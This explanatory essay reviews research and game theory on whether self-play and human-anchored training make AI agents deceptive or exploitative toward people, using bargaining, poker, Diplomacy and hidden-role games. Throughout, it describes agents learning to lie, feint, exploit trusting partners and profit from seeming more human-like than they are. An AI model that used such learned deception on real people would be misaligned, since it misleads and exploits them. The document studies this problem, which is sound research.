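# Does training an AI against copies of itself make it manipulative toward people? Evidence from negotiation, poker, Diplomacy and hidden-role games

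## Self-play, the games, and what people count as manipulative

Self-play trains an AI system to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method with strategies that surpass human expertise in Go, chess, poker and several video games. People don't accuse chess programs of manipulating them, but they could make that accusation in games that involve bargaining, promises or secret loyalties. AI systems now play these games too, often against people. Does practice against copies make a system more likely to treat those people in ways they would call manipulative?

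It is not obvious whether self-play makes an agent manipulative toward people, because people don't share the agent's habits as its copy does. The copy knows every trick the agent has found, so it may soon learn to counter them, and simple lies may stop working long before the agent tries them on a person. But the copy also picks up any private signals and odd conventions the agent develops, which a person who plays against it later won't know. Self-play could therefore produce an agent that seldom lies but still confuses or exploits ordinary people. It could equally produce a very good liar, because the agent trained on a listener that was hard to fool.

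### How self-play works

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical reward instead of from examples of correct moves. Its policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, depending on what the player can observe. At the start the policy may be random. In self-play, the agent and its copy play a game to the end, and each receives a score, such as the chips it won or the value of the goods it bargained for. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high scores become more probable. The copy takes over the adjusted policy, or one saved a little earlier, and the two play again, often millions of times. Nobody tells the agent what a bluff or a promise is, but it learns to bluff more often if bluffing raises its score.

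*TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training for the strategy video game StarCraft II, points out that once the training program has picked an opponent, the learner can treat that opponent as part of the environment, much like the map. The agent then moves toward a best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given, fixed way of playing. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, if π₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's payoff, then

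BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

This formula has no term for honesty or for people. Other players enter only through π₋ᵢ, the strategies of the opponents used in training. Much therefore depends on who those opponents were, and papers use "self-play" for at least three different kinds.

In strict self-play, an agent trains against a live copy of itself. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes the oldest and simplest version, "naive" self-play, in which the opponent is always the latest policy. An agent trained this way can cycle between strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor each time. A common remedy is to draw opponents at random from older versions too, so that the agent has to keep beating them. With both methods, the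 opponent comes out of the same learning process as the agent and changes as the agent changes.

Negotiation research in particular has stretched the term "self-play" to cover training against a frozen partner. Researchers fit a model to records of human play, freeze it, and let the agent practise against it. The partner never adapts, so if it tends to give in when the agent repeats a demand, the agent can learn to repeat the demand forever, and nothing in training will penalise it. Such an experiment is evidence about what happens when an agent optimises against a stationary target, but it provides little evidence about training an agent against copies of itself.

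A frozen partner is also easy to confuse with anchoring, which uses an imitation of human play to restrain the agent rather than as a partner to train against. An anchored agent may well train against live copies of itself, but it is penalized for straying from the imitation.

Other systems train in a mixed population. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, learned in a "league", a growing collection of diverse agents that played one another. In population-based training, many agents learn side by side, and altered versions of the stronger ones replace the weakest. Such mixtures guard against the circling problem, but they make it hard to tell whether any one habit of the finished agent came from playing against copies.

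### The games

The simplest relevant games are about dividing items. Two players see the same small set of objects, such as books, hats and balls, and each has private values for them. They exchange messages or offers and must agree on who takes what. If they fail, both usually get little or nothing. This is a mixed-motive game, meaning the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Both gain when each item goes to the player who values it more, but both want the larger share. The most obvious thing for a player to lie about is how much they value each item.

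In poker, each player holds cards that the others cannot see, and bets on them. The pot goes to the best hand, or to the only player who hasn't folded. Poker is zero-sum, so one player's gain is exactly the others' loss. Players don't need to speak, because a bet signals how strong a player's cards are, and a large bet on a weak hand is a bluff.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European great power before the First World War. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Every army and fleet is equally strong, so an attack on a defended territory needs support from other units, which may belong to another player. Players rarely do well without allies, but agreements aren't binding, and only one player can win outright, by controlling more than half of the board's 34 supply centres. Players in full-press Diplomacy can send each other free-form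 private messages between moves, while no-press Diplomacy allows no messages. Because orders are written down, they can be checked for broken commitments, where a player states an intention to act and later makes moves that contradict it.

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us divide players into a small team whose members usually know one another and a majority who do not know whom to trust. The players talk, accuse one another and vote. Members of the small team lose if the others find them out, so they have to hide which side they are on, mostly by lying.

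### Four charges

People who call an agent manipulative may mean that it is exploitative (it profits from another player's weakness), opaque (outsiders cannot read what it is doing) or deceptive. Deception here means behaviour that causes a false belief in another player and is selected because it does so. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it similarly, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. That definition leaves open whether the system has beliefs or intentions, which suits a trained agent because one can at least ask what its training rewarded. A fourth meaning is perceived manipulation, a person's own judgement that another player lied to them, misled them or used them unfairly, whether or not it happened.

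The charges overlap, but each can be true without the others. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who plays paper every time after noticing that an opponent favours rock is exploiting that opponent without lying.

Suppose that two copies learning to divide a pile of objects come to use asking for the hat first to mean "I care most about the balls". Both copies understand this, but a person who hears the request hands over the hat, finds that the agent still wants the balls, and feels cheated. The person did end up with a false belief, but training kept the signal because it helped the copies coordinate, not because it misled anyone. The signal is one of several possible conventions, and it works only if both players use it. It is opaque to the person rather than deceptive, though the person may still call it a lie.

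Deception can also occur where hardly anyone would feel manipulated. Park and colleagues describe how AlphaStar learned to send forces to one area as a distraction while planning to attack elsewhere. StarCraft players cannot see the whole map, and such feints are ordinary good play.

The best evidence that people can fail to notice deception comes from a bargaining experiment. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) shows how a selfish negotiator could lie and still look fair. Suppose a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5, while she wants only the apples, at $10 each. If both are honest, an even split gives him the oranges and one apple, worth $20 to him, and gives her two apples, worth $20 to her. Now suppose she claims to like all fruit equally. Giving him the three oranges and her the three apples then looks fair,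 but his share is worth $15 to him and hers is worth $30 to her. The paper calls this the fixed-pie lie because it exploits the common assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

The researchers gave 75 online participants a scripted dialogue with an imaginary partner, followed by an offer that was the same in every version. When the partner had told the fixed-pie lie, 88% accepted the offer, compared with 58% when the partner had described its preferences truthfully. Participants also rated the liar's offer as fairer, at 3.73 on a five-point scale against 2.81 for the honest partner's, and their trust in the two partners did not differ. The honest partner's statements had let participants see that it was keeping the larger share.

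So people may not notice when they are deceived, and may feel badly treated even when they are not. The participants only imagined the negotiation, the groups were small, and no trained agent took part. They also rated fairness, which is not quite the same as accusing someone of manipulation. Still, the result is enough to show that researchers cannot measure perceived manipulation by counting lies, or measure lying by counting complaints.

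### Which tactics people accept

Research on negotiation ethics gives some indication of which tactics people consider inappropriate. Its standard instrument is the Self-Reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS) scale. Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*, asked MBA students on a negotiation course to rate the appropriateness of 30 tactics on a seven-point scale, and found that the ratings fell into five groups. Pollack's *How SINS ful Are You?*, a mediator's summary of the work, lists them as traditional competitive bargaining, attacking an opponent's network, false promises, misrepresentation, and inappropriate information gathering.

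The ratings vary widely by tactic. Ohio State University's *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998) describes an earlier survey by Lewicki and Robinson, in which 1,056 students at Ohio State and Harvard rated the appropriateness of negotiating tactics. An inflated opening demand got 5.84 out of 7, and intentionally misrepresenting facts to support one's position got 1.99. In general, the students thought it acceptable to stall and to bluff about the deal they would take, but not to lie outright.

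The general public also accepts tough bargaining more readily than misrepresentation. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) adapted the SINS scale to ask which tactics people would authorise. Some respondents imagined negotiating in person, and others imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them. Among 741 US adults, tough bargaining averaged 5.18 out of 7 and withholding information 5.09, while misrepresentation averaged 3.69 and the manipulative use of negative emotion, such as strategic anger, 3.40. The 3.69 for misrepresentation is not directly comparable with the students' 1.99, because the question was worded differently and the later survey's items include lying about one's own goals and exaggerating one's alternatives, which many people regard as part of haggling.

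False promises are the tactic that matters most for Diplomacy, and researchers in this field generally consider them clearly unethical, like lies about facts. Mell and colleagues' scale has no item on them. Experience seems to make people judge false promises less harshly, since Pollack reports that students who had negotiated before were more accepting of them than novices were, though less accepting of the traditional hard tactics.

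All these surveys measure what people would do or authorise, which is a weakness here because a person may be more lenient about a lie told on their own behalf than about one told to them. Participants who imagined programming an agent endorsed deceptive tactics more than those who imagined negotiating in person (4.17 against 3.86). Experience also changes the answers. In a further experiment by Mell and colleagues, people who had just faced a tough automated bargainer became more willing to let their own agent deceive, even though the bargainer had not deceived them.

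People's own views of deception in negotiation differ from the views they expect others to hold. Mason, Wiley and Ames, in *From belief to deceit* (2018), asked 125 US adults which of three views was closest to their own. Only 7% chose the view that negotiation is a game in which some deception is natural and expected; 55% preferred to weigh costs and benefits, and 38% held that ordinary ethics apply. Yet even that last group guessed that a quarter of others saw negotiation as a game. A person negotiating with an AI agent may therefore partly expect it to lie and still resent the lie.

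The rules of a game can permit lying. Schweitzer (2005) distinguishes aggressive play within a game's rules from wilful violation of its explicit or implicit rules, and counts only the violation as unethical. By that standard, it is acceptable to bluff in poker or to deny being a werewolf in Werewolf. Diplomacy's written rules permit broken promises, though some players hold one another to unwritten rules. In a bargaining task, two strangers dividing books and hats may have no shared understanding of whether lying is allowed. Because the same lie can be acceptable in one game but not in another, a higher rate of lying in Werewolf than in a bargaining task is not evidence that an agent is more manipulative.

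Answering the question directly would require agents that play the same game for the same reward and differ only in how they trained. One would train against live copies of itself, another against a frozen imitation of humans, and a third against copies with anchoring added. People would play each agent and then say whether it had lied to them, misled them or used them unfairly. Separately, the researchers would check the record for actual deception and broken commitments. The players should not know which agent they face, and any label of "human" or "AI" should be the same throughout, because the label alone may affect their verdict. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) shows how to isolate that effect. All of its players were human, but the researchers presented some of them as AI.

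Existing work tends to measure either how players behave or how people judge them, but not both. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) measured behaviour in a game of conquest with negotiation. Human players followed through on 65.4% of their deals, and the reference agents, built on language models, on 70.2%. By that measure the people were, if anything, slightly less reliable than the agents, but follow-through rates don't show whom the players thought treacherous. Gratch and colleagues did collect people's judgements, but only of a scripted partner. Neither study varied the training partner.

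## Theory: what training against a copy rewards

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

The strongest theoretical case for self-play comes from two-player zero-sum games, such as chess or poker played one against one. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. A strategy may be random, such as "play rock one time in three". John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind

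max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most that the first player can secure against an opponent who always finds the best reply. The right side is the least to which the second player can hold the first when the first always finds the best reply. Because the two are equal, the first player has a strategy that wins at least v on average, whatever the opponent does. This is the minimax guarantee. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that principled self-play algorithms converge to a strategy with this guarantee. Naive self-play is not principled in this sense, because it can cycle through strategies forever. In a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage, v is zero, so an agent that has converged will not lose on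 average to anyone, including people it has never played.

The guarantee is only about not losing. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy plays each move a third of the time, so it breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, but doesn't exploit that habit. The guarantee also holds when the game has several equilibria, because a player's strategy from any one of them secures v against the opponent's strategy from any other. An agent can therefore avoid losing to humans on average without knowing anything about their habits.

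### More players, or something to share

The guarantee no longer holds with three players. Suppose three people each secretly pick heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If all three flip coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them secretly use the same coin flip, the third will differ half the time whatever they do, and will lose $1 a round on average. Alliances like this are common in Diplomacy. Self-play can still work in practice when a game has more than two players but little room for alliances, and Bakhtin and colleagues give six-player poker as an example.

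Shared interests cause a different problem, even with two players. If two copies must choose which side of the road to drive on, either side works as long as both choose the same one. Whichever side the copies favour slightly at the start earns a slightly higher score, so training strengthens that preference until both always drive there. The result doesn't depend on which side human drivers use, and more training won't correct a mismatch because the copies already score perfectly.

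Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about language. A complex game may allow arbitrarily many ways to cooperate, and people use only a small subset of them. An agent that learned to communicate from scratch with its copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They argue that self-play alone cannot guarantee good results with people in such games, even with infinite computing power, and self-play Diplomacy agents have done poorly among human-like players.

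### The ultimatum game

In mixed-motive games the equilibria also differ in who gets what. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Almost any division can be an equilibrium. If the responder will reject anything under $4 out of $10, the proposer does best to offer exactly $4, and the responder can't gain by changing its policy.

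Copies that play single rounds, without memory, will tend toward the least generous of these equilibria. A responder gets $1 for accepting a $1 offer and nothing for rejecting it, so training makes acceptance more likely. Once the responder accepts $1, a proposer earns more by keeping $9 than by keeping $6. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) reports that simulated populations in which players imitate more successful ones also often evolve toward offering nothing and demanding nothing.

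*Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) reports that people, by contrast, most commonly offer 40% to 50% of the money, which responders typically accept, and reject offers of 10% about 90% of the time. A proposer that had learned from its copy to offer $1 out of $10 would therefore keep $9 in about one game out of ten, an average of about 90 cents a game, when an even split would have earned it nearly $5. It would be both greedy and bad at the game. As a responder, it would be too easy to exploit, because it would accept any offer, however small.

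The usual explanation for the rejections is that people consider low offers unfair and will pay to punish them, although *Ultimatum game* (2023) argues that regret can account for several of the same results. The human convention an agent would need to learn also varies by culture, with mean offers ranging from 26% to 58% in *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*. An agent can't simply win goodwill by offering more, since people may see extremely generous offers as manipulative and insincere, as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes. A $1 offer contains no lie, so if the person on the other side feels used, the cause is that the agent learned its terms from a partner with no sense of fairness.

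The prediction of near-zero offers assumes that the copies don't remember earlier rounds or value later rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes learners that take turns in the two roles, remember the previous round and value later rewards. These learners can reach fair splits, because a responder that turns down a low offer now may get a better one later. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) found that neural-network bargainers sometimes forced fairer results with threats that are non-credible in classical game theory, meaning that carrying them out would leave the agent worse off. So self-play doesn't always make agents stingy, but it includes no information from people about which splits they would accept.

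### Why lying to a copy stops paying

Now let the players talk. Suppose an item is good or bad with equal chance, and only the seller knows which. A good item is worth $10 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $6. The seller wants a sale either way and always says "good". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the item is good, given the message, is

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½,

exactly what it was before the seller spoke. A buyer that trains against this seller learns to ignore the message. Its estimate stays at 50%, the item is worth $5 to it on average, and it declines to pay $6. The seller earns nothing by lying.

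Suppose a person replaces the buyer, believes the seller 90% of the time, and buys whenever they believe the seller. Each time they buy, they pay $6 for something worth $5 on average. They lose an average of 90 cents per meeting and pay for a bad item in 45% of meetings, even though the seller's policy hasn't changed. The 90% figure is invented, but people do lean toward trust. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes humans as generally poor at detecting deception, and cites truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are telling the truth.

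Training against a copy thus removes the reward for the lie but may leave the lie in place. Once the buyer ignores the message, the seller gets the same reward whatever it says, so it has no incentive to become honest. Whether the person has been deceived, in the sense of holding a false belief that training selected for, depends on the agent's history. If "good" won sales early on, while the copy still acted on the message, training selected it for the false beliefs it produced. If the seller began by saying "good" at random and never had a reason to stop, the person has only misinterpreted a meaningless message.

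When lying stops working, the two agents still don't settle into honest trade. If the seller told the truth and the buyer trusted it, the seller would earn $3 per meeting on average and the buyer would gain $2, so both would do better than with no sale. But two learning agents can't sustain this arrangement, because as soon as the buyer trusts the word "good", the seller can double its income by using it for bad items too.

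### Cheap talk

Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) lists the properties that make lying possible: sending a message does not reduce the sender's payoff, does not commit the sender to anything, and has no inherent link to what the sender does. The standard model is Crawford and Sobel's (1982). In the seller's case, suppose the item's quality ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer hears a message and forms an estimate a. The buyer loses (a − ω)², so wants the estimate to be exact. The seller loses (a − ω − b)², so wants it to be too high by b, the bias.

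Exact reports cannot last in this model. If the buyer believed them, the seller would add b to each one, the buyer would learn to subtract it, and the seller would add more. Vague reports can last because the seller has only a few messages to choose from. With b = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for qualities below 0.3 and one for qualities above it, and the buyer estimates the quality as the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A seller whose item is exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so no seller gains by sending the wrong message. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the buyer's average loss as the sum of ℓ³/12 over the ranges, where ℓ is the length of each. In this example the loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, when the buyer learns nothing.

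Another equilibrium, called babbling, always exists. In it, the seller's messages are unrelated to quality and the buyer ignores them. When the seller's bias is large enough, babbling is the only equilibrium. This is the case for a seller who wants a sale whatever the quality.

Equilibria matter here because, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an informative protocol that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, whatever the architecture. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested this by simulation. They gave a sender and a receiver separate, very simple learning algorithms and had them play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with six possible qualities, 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias. Most pairs converged to an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling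 was the only equilibrium. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, trained agents on a related game and also found that communication increased with shared interest.

Copies end up babbling when their interests are opposed, but when their interests partly coincide, they talk usefully in a code of their own. Nothing in the game ties a given message to a given quality, so Condorelli and Furlan had to renumber the messages in each simulation to compare them. A person who joined one of these games couldn't tell from the message itself whether it meant high quality or low.

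This limits the seller example. An agent can fool a person by saying "good" only if its messages are words, which requires the agent to have started with human language or a designer to have attached English labels to its signals. Listeners in training can also tie messages to their ordinary meanings, but the agent can lie to those same listeners. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) tests variations of its model in which some receivers take every message at face value, or in which departing from the natural vocabulary slightly reduces the sender's payoff. In these variations, the learning sender settles on the natural vocabulary.

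### When deception still pays

The argument that lying to a copy stops working assumes that the copy adapts to the lies. Calvano and colleagues studied the extreme case, a receiver who always knows the sender's current policy and responds perfectly to it. With aligned interests, the sender learned to communicate well even if its first messages carried no information. With a biased sender, learning never settled. In simulations, the sender used one or a few vague messages for the highest qualities. For lower qualities it kept exaggerating, describing each one with the message for the next one up. The receiver corrected for this at once, so the meanings of the messages kept changing, but the messages stayed highly informative. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. The claim that only equilibrium protocols survive is therefore too strong, at least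 when the receiver adapts this quickly.

A receiver that learns more slowly than the sender would be worse off. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that the sender will exaggerate more and more to influence responses that have already changed, and that its messages may become less informative or lose all meaning. They have not tested this, but if exaggeration grows over time, anyone who learned last month's meanings will overestimate today's items. A person who plays only a few games against a fully trained agent has little time to learn what its messages mean.

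Training the seller partly against older versions of the buyer, the usual fix for circling in self-play, may make this worse, because some of those versions will still believe what the seller says. Suppose one training buyer in ten buys 90% of the time when told "good" and never when told "bad", while the other nine ignore all messages and never buy. The seller then earns an average of 54 cents per meeting by always saying "good" and 27 cents by telling the truth, so a few gullible buyers are enough to keep lying profitable.

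If every training buyer is a fixed imitation of that same trusting person, the buyer never becomes less trusting. The lie earns $5.40 per meeting against $2.70 for the truth, even after a million games. The agent therefore learns to deceive a model of the people it will later meet.

One partner may still manipulate the other even when both keep learning. When Condorelli and Furlan made low qualities more common than high ones, the sender did better than under babbling and the receiver did worse, although the receiver could have ignored the messages. They remark that the sender seems able to manipulate the receiver where theory rules it out. They have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses. This is only one result in a small model, but it is a reason not to treat the theory as certain.

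Deception can also benefit an agent that reasons about its partner more deeply than the partner reasons about it. *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues) describes artificial buyers and sellers that model each other, and *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, and the distance walked is subtracted from the buyer's reward. The seller watches, guesses what the buyer likes, and prices both fruits for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

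The simplest buyer ignores the seller and picks the fruit with the highest value after subtracting the walk, and the simplest seller infers the buyer's tastes from that choice. A more sophisticated buyer models this seller and plans around it. For example, an orange is worth 10 to the buyer and is nine steps away, an apple is worth nothing and is one step away, and each step subtracts 1. The honest choice is the orange, for a net gain of 1. The more sophisticated buyer takes the apple instead, for a net loss of 1, so that the seller will think it likes apples and charge less for the orange. It misleads the seller without being programmed to, because doing so maximizes its total reward when it has an accurate model of a trusting seller.

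A seller that models the scheming buyer becomes sceptical. When one fruit is so close that walking to it as a feint takes little effort, the seller ignores that choice and leaves its prices alone. When the buyer walks to the distant fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence of a real preference. A buyer that plans around this sceptical seller can manage only small deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away.

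These agents calculated their plans from explicit models instead of learning by self-play, and each assumed that its partner reasoned exactly one level below itself. The sequence still resembles what one would expect of naive self-play: first trust, then a trick, then a defence that makes the trick nearly useless. The outcome depends on how many levels deep the agent's eventual partner reasons. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to a depth of 1.6 levels on average, so an agent could reason well above the average person's level.

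An agent can also be more suspicious than its partner warrants. In later, similar simulations, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* shows that overly cautious agents mistake a sincere partner's behaviour for trickery and lose out as a result. A buyer trained against lying copies would make the same mistake and ignore an honest human seller, who might reasonably find it stubborn or hostile.

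### Three predictions

In two-player zero-sum games, self-play should produce agents that bluff, even against opponents who know their strategy. Unlike the seller's "good", a bet puts chips at risk. An opponent who ignored every bet would lose chips to every strong hand, so bets still carry some information and a bluff can pass for a strong hand. If good players could profit by learning how such an agent bluffs, either its training had not converged or the theory is wrong.

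In mixed-motive games, agents trained from scratch by self-play should develop conventions that people can't understand more often than they learn to lie. They should do well with their copies and badly with people, who should complain of baffling moves or unfair terms. If such agents regularly profited by making false statements that people understood and believed, that would count against this prediction.

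Agents should deceive successfully mainly when their partner is naive or has stopped learning, whether in training or in later play. An agent trained against a fixed imitation of humans should deceive people more than one trained with the same reward against copies that keep learning, and both should deceive beginners more than experienced players. The prediction fails if training against learning copies produces better deceivers, which could happen if a listener that is hard to fool forces the agent to invent lies that people can't detect either.

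## Theory: what a penalty for leaving human play does

Training against copies does not push an agent toward human habits. Anchoring adds a penalty that reduces the agent's reward more the further its play departs from an imitation of human play, called the anchor policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same penalty in the training of language models on human preferences, where the anchor is usually an earlier version of the same model, fine-tuned on example answers.

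### A single decision

Suppose the agent has to choose one action. Let π(a) be the probability that it chooses action a, τ(a) the probability that the anchor policy gives to a, and Q(a) the reward the agent expects from a. The KL divergence of the agent's policy from the anchor is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)),

summed over all actions, with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the agent moves probability onto actions that people rarely take. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, define the anchored utility as

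U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the expected reward and λ the anchor strength.

At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. The marginal value of every action must therefore equal the same constant c:

Q(a) − λ · [log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1] = c.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the human frequencies and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity showing that this solution is unique: any other policy falls short of it by λ times its KL divergence from the solution.

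Suppose an honest move is worth 5 points and people choose it 95% of the time, while a deceptive move is worth 6 and people choose it 5% of the time. The ratio of deceptive to honest play is then

(0.05/0.95) · exp(1/λ).

At λ = 10, the exponential is 1.105 and the agent deceives 5.5% of the time, only slightly more often than people do. At λ = 1, it deceives 12.5% of the time. At λ = 0.2, the exponential is 148 and the agent deceives 89% of the time. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.34.

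λ determines how many more points an unusual move must be worth than a common one before the agent plays both equally often. People choose the deceptive move one nineteenth as often as the honest one, so it must be worth λ · log 19, or about 2.9λ, more points. The same λ therefore restrains an agent much less when the stakes are higher. If the deceptive move were worth 15 points instead of 6, an agent with λ = 1 would choose it 99.9% of the time.

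When deception has a higher payoff than honesty, the exponential is greater than 1 at every finite λ, so the agent in this example always deceives more often than people do. A strong penalty can bring its rate of deception close to the human rate, but not below it.

### Several players at once: piKL-Hedge

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they are adjusting too. Jacob and colleagues deal with this by adding the penalty to Hedge, an older algorithm for finding equilibria. They call the result piKL-Hedge, and it works in rounds:

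1. Each player draws an action from its current policy.
2. Each player sees what the others did and works out what every one of its own actions would have earned against them.
3. Each player averages those earnings over all rounds so far, which gives Q(a), and updates its policy.

In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the policy for round t is

πᵗ(a) ∝ exp{ [Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κₜ₋₁ + λ) }.

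The term κ keeps the early policies from reacting too sharply to a few rounds of evidence, and it shrinks toward zero. Once it is negligible, the formula becomes the single-decision solution again. With λ = 0, the algorithm is ordinary Hedge. In Diplomacy, the agent runs hundreds of these rounds before each turn, over a shortlist of plausible orders for every player. A neural network estimates how good each resulting position would be.

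The penalty can also settle which convention the players adopt. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. People choose A 90% of the time, and both players are anchored to that habit. If each plays A with probability p, then A earns p on average and B earns 1 − p, so at a solution

p/(1 − p) = 9 · exp((2p − 1)/λ).

At λ = 1 the equation has one solution, p = 0.957, so the players choose A about 96% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it has three solutions. In the first, the players practically always choose A. In the second, they almost always choose B and play A only about once in 2,400 games. Neither player would switch to A alone, because A earns almost nothing against a partner who plays B. In the third, they choose A 36% of the time, but this solution is unstable, because gradual learners who start above 36% drift to A and those who start below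 it drift to B. The second solution disappears once λ exceeds about 0.18.

A weak anchor may therefore leave two copies with a convention that people rarely use. The copies would score almost perfectly with each other but match a human partner only 10% of the time. A stronger anchor rules this out, and the strength needed grows with what the players gain by matching.

Something similar happens with the meanings of words. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) applied piKL-Hedge to games in which a speaker names an object and a listener has to pick it out. Without an anchor, calling a blue patch "purple" and a purple one "green" is as good an equilibrium as ordinary English, provided both players do it. The researchers anchored both players to the words' default meanings. On four sets of human judgements, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.96 with people's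 answers, slightly better than the standard model's 0.95.

The speaker and listener had the same interests in those games, so neither had a reason to lie. When interests conflict, the anchor can work against people because it keeps the AI speaking their language. A customer can believe an anchored seller's lies, but wouldn't understand a seller that used a private code.

### One λ for other people, another for the agent

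Some people play much more carefully than others, and a single λ doesn't capture this. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore introduced DiL-piKL, short for distributional lambda piKL. In each round, every player draws a λ from a probability distribution and updates its policy with that value. Each λ can be thought of as a type of player, and the higher the λ, the more closely that type sticks to human play instead of pursuing reward.

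A mixture of types predicts different behaviour from any single type. If λ is equally likely to be 10, 1 or 0.2 in the earlier example, the average share of deception is 36%, and a single λ of about 0.43 predicts nearly the same figure. The two predictions differ greatly, however, for a blunder that people make half the time even though it loses them 5 points. A player with λ = 0.43 would make it less than once in 100,000 decisions, while the mixture makes it 13% of the time, because players with a high λ still make it often. An agent that plans around the mixture therefore allows for such blunders.

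The agent doesn't have to play like the population it assumes. Bakhtin and colleagues' Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, draws every player's λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 while it computes the equilibrium, then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It uses higher values only on the first turn, so that its openings look more like human ones. An order that people choose a thousandth as often as the alternative carries an extra penalty of λ · log 1,000. That is 0.69 at λ = 0.1, most of the value of a game scored from 0 to 1, but only 0.0007 at λ = 0.0001. So the penalty barely restrains the agent's own choice, although it strongly shapes what the agent expects from other people.

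The algorithm computes the other players' responses as if the agent were an ordinary member of the population, because people at the table don't know its λ. The agent can therefore profit from being mistaken for a player who follows human habits more closely than it does.

The λ assumed for others also determines how closely training resembles self-play. If λ is zero for everyone, the players are copies with no penalty for leaving human play. If it is practically infinite for everyone except the agent, the others become a fixed imitation of humans, and the agent learns a best response to them. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a comparison agent, BRBot, this way. Values in between give partners that learn but keep some human habits.

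Those habits include trust. The seller who calls every item "good" loses its sales once an unanchored buyer learns to ignore the message. If the buyer is instead anchored to people who buy 90% of the time when they hear "good", its ratio of buying to declining is 9 · exp(−1/λ), with λ in dollars, because each purchase loses it $1 on average. At λ = 1 the buyer still buys 77% of the time, and at $6 per purchase the seller takes in $4.61 per meeting. At λ = 0.2 the buyer buys only 6% of the time, and the seller takes in 34 cents. Lying can therefore stay profitable throughout live self-play against an anchored partner, even though that partner learns.

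They also include resentment of unfair terms. In the ultimatum game, an unanchored copy learns to accept $1 out of $10, an offer people reject about 90% of the time. An anchored responder's odds of accepting are (0.1/0.9) · exp(1/λ), so at λ = 1 it accepts 23% of the time. The proposer then earns an average of $2.09 by offering $1 and nearly $5 by offering half, so it learns to offer more. At the same λ, training rewards an agent both for respecting people's sense of fairness and for abusing their trust.

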